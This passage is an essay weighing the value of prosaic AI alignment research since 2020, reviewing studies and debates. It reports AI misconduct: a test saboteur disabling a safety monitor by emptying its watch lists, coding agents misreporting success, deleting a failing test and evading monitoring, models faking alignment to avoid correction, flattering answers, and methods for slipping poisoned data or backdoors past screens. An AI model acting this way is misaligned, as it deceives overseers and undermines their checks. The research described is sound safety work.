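| Essays of 2020–21 | Small directly; moderate as a guide to results for people who followed AI risk | Many applicants in 2020–22 naming the essays as their reason |
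| Using GPT-3 | Moderate until ChatGPT | Records showing that most people changed topic before they had access |
| Published scaling laws | Large for the builders of GPT-3; small for most others | Safety researchers changing topic in early 2020 and citing them |
| Success of human feedback | Large, especially for the choice of topic | Equally fast growth in safety topics with no commercial use |
| ChatGPT | The largest for the number of people after 2022 | Submission dates showing that the rise began earlier, or proof that safety papers grew no faster than other papers on language models |
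| Hiring by AI companies | Large, but mostly a result of the models' success | Evidence that most of those hired were already doing prosaic safety research |

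## Was prosaic alignment the right place to send people?

Prosaic alignment was the right place for most of the people who joined or moved after 2020. People who wrote about scaling were largely right about what kind of AI was coming, and research on that kind of AI has found real faults and fixed some. But researchers have dealt mainly with faults that people can recognise and measure, and much stronger systems may have faults that are harder to detect.

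### Was the forecast right?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 descend from scaled language models. Developers still start by training a very large network to predict text, then add reinforcement learning and connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or command line, so that it can carry out long tasks.

Orthonormal's suggestion in July 2020 that a later GPT model might be transformative without any new breakthrough has held up well. So has the more cautious view of GPT-3's builders, who expected that prediction alone would need to be supplemented with reinforcement learning. Jones predicted the right kind of system but expected it much too soon. Researchers who took these forecasts seriously and began to study language models were studying the predecessors of today's systems, and a different kind of AI has yet to arrive.

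Studying the right system isn't enough to make the research worthwhile, since someone can do it for six years and learn nothing that makes the system safer.

### What did the research find?

Training on human feedback is the field's clearest practical success. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training an AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered testing the idea with feedback from a computer program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. That first project went surprisingly well.

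Human feedback was harder to apply to language. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype with an older type of language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to pursue at a larger scale. OpenAI's team didn't finish its first language project, which used GPT-2, until 2019. By 2022 that work had led to InstructGPT, which people preferred to the original GPT-3. The method didn't need a large model, but human feedback can bring out few abilities in a network that can barely write a paragraph.

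Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build later ones, so a model that tried to sabotage the company could do a lot of damage. In a more recent paper, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual checks would detect such a model. They told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained new models on what remained. This gave them three saboteurs, which they mixed with two harmless models.

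An automated auditor tried about 700 starting instructions on the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. In one transcript, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of things to look for.

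The automated auditor did much worse by itself, and its overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually described the other two models' sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence by averaging over thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide, so we can't learn much from the experiment about a model that does. Still, nobody could have run even this easy test in 2019, because GPT-2 couldn't do the kind of work a saboteur would have to spoil.

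### Training data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for harmful content, among other defences, and two studies from late 2026 found ways to get bad data past such a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would pass a screen like Anthropic's and still make a small research model misaligned, and they let Claude practise against the screen. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result shows that such data exists, but it is weaker evidence about how likely an attack is, because an outside attacker might not get to practise like this.

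In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, still answered in English. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The extra data had created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

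The longer training wasn't the cause. The original 5,000 lists produced no German even when the researchers trained on them for just as many steps. Using 20 times as many Michael lists, with no ordinary ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The same pattern appeared in several other experiments:

| Behaviour with the trigger present | Poisoned examples only | Rate | Poisoned and clean examples | Rate |
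|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 and 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Talking like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 8.1% | 600 and 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 970 | 6.7% | 194 and 776 | 15.7% |
| Mistaking other digits for a 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 500 and 9,000 | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the tendency to speak German is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is the weight on the task of continuing a list and *b* is the weight on the name Michael. The task counts three times as much because it takes up more of the prompt. In the poisoned data the task and the name always occur together, so any weights with 3*a* + *b* = 1 fit. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest that fit are *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. When Michael asks an ordinary question, there is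 no list to continue, so the tendency is only 0.1 and the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task but no tendency to speak German, which pushes *a* to zero, so *b* must rise to 1 to fit the poisoned data.

The misalignment result matters most for safety because it concerns a method that safety researchers recommend. In inoculation prompting, developers who can't remove some bad behaviour from the training data add an instruction that asks for it. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on small tasks, with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After training on a mix of these and clean examples, the model gave more misaligned answers when that instruction was present, even on questions unrelated to the tasks. The cheating examples would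 have seemed nearly harmless if tested by themselves.

This study needed less scale than the others. Most of its models had four to eight billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and the last row of the table comes from a tiny image classifier. A researcher could have found the basic effect in 2010. But an image classifier can't answer questions, so the researchers needed language models to show that the effect can make an assistant behave badly.

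### What if the field had started in 2010?

If work on current systems is useful, an earlier group might also have gained from it. The commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* who imagined a safety organisation aligning the AI of 2010 also worried that the organisation would have been a target for a takeover, citing nanotechnology as a warning. In the commenter's telling, the money came too early, and established academics and companies pushed out Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. They then spent the money on ordinary materials science and called it nanotechnology.

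Another commenter thought the group could have made a lasting contribution by collecting data. ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, had helped researchers for years, and so had similar datasets for language. Many alignment plans involve predicting what people prefer, but in 2020 this commenter could find only two datasets for that task, then added a third that had just come out.

The work of 2017 to 2020 partly answers the question. Learning from human preferences carried over to language models, but work on side effects in simulated worlds lasted less well. If a group had started in 2010, most of its results about particular algorithms would probably have become obsolete. It could have kept its data, staff and their experience of turning ideas into working systems, which Christiano thinks theorists undervalue. That might have been worth having, but a group that started in 2017 gained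 much the same in far less time.

### Did the field choose the easy problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field has mostly wasted its growth. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to the drunkard who searches for his keys under the streetlight, the story Jones had puzzled over in 2020. He argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, and that humanity's survival probably depends on solving other problems.

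He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because funders can see whether Bob is making progress but can't easily see whether his progress matters.

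Wentworth thinks AI companies choose in a similar way. A company head who wants to win the race and needs a safety plan will prefer an expert whose views seem compatible with racing. He also thinks newcomers avoid the hardest problems because they see no way to start. He blames recruitment through university clubs and would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate.

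One LessWrong user who later reviewed the essay thought it did more harm than good. This reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible, because people should favour problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people at the MATS training programme. Leo Gao had pointed out that most work in many fields is poor while a few people still do good work, so Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but doubted that researchers must always aim straight at the central problem, since some do great work by following their curiosity.

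Wentworth says he assumes the field has failed and leaves the argument for that to other posts. His essay therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that this one did. It does weaken the growth in papers, jobs and grants after 2020 as evidence that the research was valuable, since they would have multiplied either way as long as the research produced visible results.

Eliciting latent knowledge and debate are both prosaic, so his example also doesn't set prosaic alignment against agent foundations. Of the two problems, Alice leaves the one he considers more important. His complaint is at least as much about which prosaic problems people keep working on as about sending them to prosaic alignment in the first place. The studies of training data fit his account of companies poorly, because Anthropic helped publish evidence of weaknesses in defences it relies on.

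### Could solving visible problems make things worse?

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, raised another objection in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and illegible if they are likely to overlook it. Leaders probably won't release a powerful AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but they may well release one with a problem they don't understand. Solving legible problems can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

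Suppose leaders are waiting for a fix that will take eight years, while a problem they haven't noticed will take ten to solve. They will release the AI two years too soon. If more researchers join the work on the fix and finish it in five years, the AI will come out five years too soon. On this view, well-meaning researchers can make the world less safe by finishing the fix sooner.

The argument depends on leaders being willing to delay a release over known problems, and several commenters doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If obvious faults don't delay a release, fixing them doesn't speed it up. Dai replied that his argument then applies only to the problems that really would hold up a release. The argument still holds with that limit, but it covers much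 less research.

Another commenter thought prosaic researchers mostly accept Dai's reasoning but disagree with him about which problems are legible. Buck Shlegeris, for example, had described looking for problems that AI companies were neglecting but would need to solve later. Many technical faults are obscure to executives, even if every safety researcher knows about them. Dai is more worried about philosophical questions, which he expects leaders to keep overlooking. A critic answered that most of those questions could wait if people first built an AI that accepts correction. Dai worries about who would decide on the corrections.

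Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and prosaic researchers are well placed to do this. Developers had little reason to fear that clean examples could activate bad ones until the study of diluted data showed it in a chart anyone could understand. An argument about an ideal agent would rarely persuade a company leader so quickly. But Dai's reasoning also suggests that researchers should be more willing to move on once they have made a problem obvious, because companies then have their own reasons to fix it.

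### Did human feedback speed up the race?

Training on human feedback is the main test of these worries, because it made language models easier to sell. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave human feedback most of the credit.

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He thought the work might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He expected companies to adopt human feedback eventually, even without his work.

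Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He thought a lasting increase of this size might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and that general AI might have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The critic thought money that followed ChatGPT was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly toward general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies, which these figures don't include.

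They still disagreed about how much of this came from human feedback. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 trained mainly on highly rated examples and a later one trained with a full human-feedback method. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest, and that a free, simple chat window mattered more. Another commenter had been unimpressed by the earlier version's conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been built without the method, and called it "economically unviable". That was evidence against Christiano's view, but it depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

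Even ten weeks is not a large loss if the research was useful. In the earlier worked example, where prosaic researchers were scarce, moving one person to prosaic work was worth about two months. The shortage was less severe in the real field, so each move was worth less, but many people gained from having a working method to study. Christiano also argued that an extra week in 2018 would have achieved little, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk.

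Someone else in the discussion argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed human feedback anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research makes a difference by getting something done sooner or in a different way. That is fair, but it applies to the work's harms as well as its benefits.

Christiano took another objection more seriously. Human feedback can teach a model to avoid whatever looks bad to people, which may hide a problem without removing it. He replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that companies would otherwise hide problems with cruder fixes. But he accepted that if the approach can't work for powerful AI, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real. He thought the existing arguments made such a failure plausible but not 90% likely.

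### Will today's methods work on stronger models?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but worries about later ones. He would expect researchers to succeed if they only had to remove faults that people can easily detect. He thinks the field hasn't yet faced the problems that give reason to expect alignment to be hard.

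One of those reasons is that people will have to supervise systems smarter than they are. A person can now read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, perhaps with help if the record is long. That stops working once the model's actions are too complicated for anyone to follow.

Another is that a model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways this could happen. He gave a 5–10% chance that predicting text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and has since cut that to 1–5%. He gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character the model had learned from text. Researchers have seen this happen, but so far the misaligned characters have been easy to spot and often write down their intentions.

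His largest figure, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. If a company trains an AI to run a business for years, training rewards the AI for pursuing money, influence and staying switched on, because these all help it do the job. With enough training, it may become an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to pretend to be aligned, because people would otherwise change its goals. Once it pretends well, training no longer corrects it. Hubinger thinks developers have done too little training of this kind to cause the problem, but are moving towards it.

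He and his co-authors described this worry in 2019. It also resembles what much of the field was studying before GPT-3. Language models came first, but some of the older ideas about agents may become more useful as developers add more reinforcement learning.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought Hubinger was giving too little weight to today's models, which show that intelligence doesn't always look like the ruthless optimisation many people had expected. The commenter also thought reinforcement learning selects only weakly for dangerous goals, so developers might never do enough of it to overcome a model's harmless starting point. The evidence from current models counts in favour of this view, but it comes from the reinforcement learning companies have done so far, and Hubinger is concerned about what happens when they do much more.

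Current models aren't faultless either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, a co-author of the study of diluted data, considers existing methods a success but not nearly reliable enough for general AI. Evans found that Claude gave a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting if the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI instead.

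Hubinger's remedies are nearly all prosaic. They include interpretability, which may reveal what a model is thinking even if it has learned to behave well under observation. They also include "model organisms", real models that researchers deliberately misalign so they can measure whether a remedy works. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares them to the fruit flies of biology. Hubinger most wants to use them next to study reinforcement learning on long tasks, before misalignment appears there by itself. His assessment supports moving people to harder prosaic problems, but it hardly shows that they should have stayed out of prosaic alignment.

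### Which problems still need people?

By August 2026 AI agents could do some of the easier work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception and flattery. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and used the test scores to improve the method. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best results beat those achieved with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety.

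The contest favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea, while the agents could try many and learn from the results. Anthropic also cautions that the tests are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, the kind of training Hubinger worries about most.

Hubinger supports handing as much alignment research as possible to AI, but he doesn't think people can put off the hard problems until that happens. They first have to align the AI that will do this research, which may require solving some of those problems. They also need to understand the problems well enough to judge its answers, and a race between companies may leave little time at the end.

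In 2020, a newcomer could do a lot of good by finding a way to measure a known fault and then reducing it. Agents can now do much of the work of reducing measured faults, so Wentworth's warning about easy problems applies more strongly to a newcomer in late 2026 than in 2020. People are now most needed for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.
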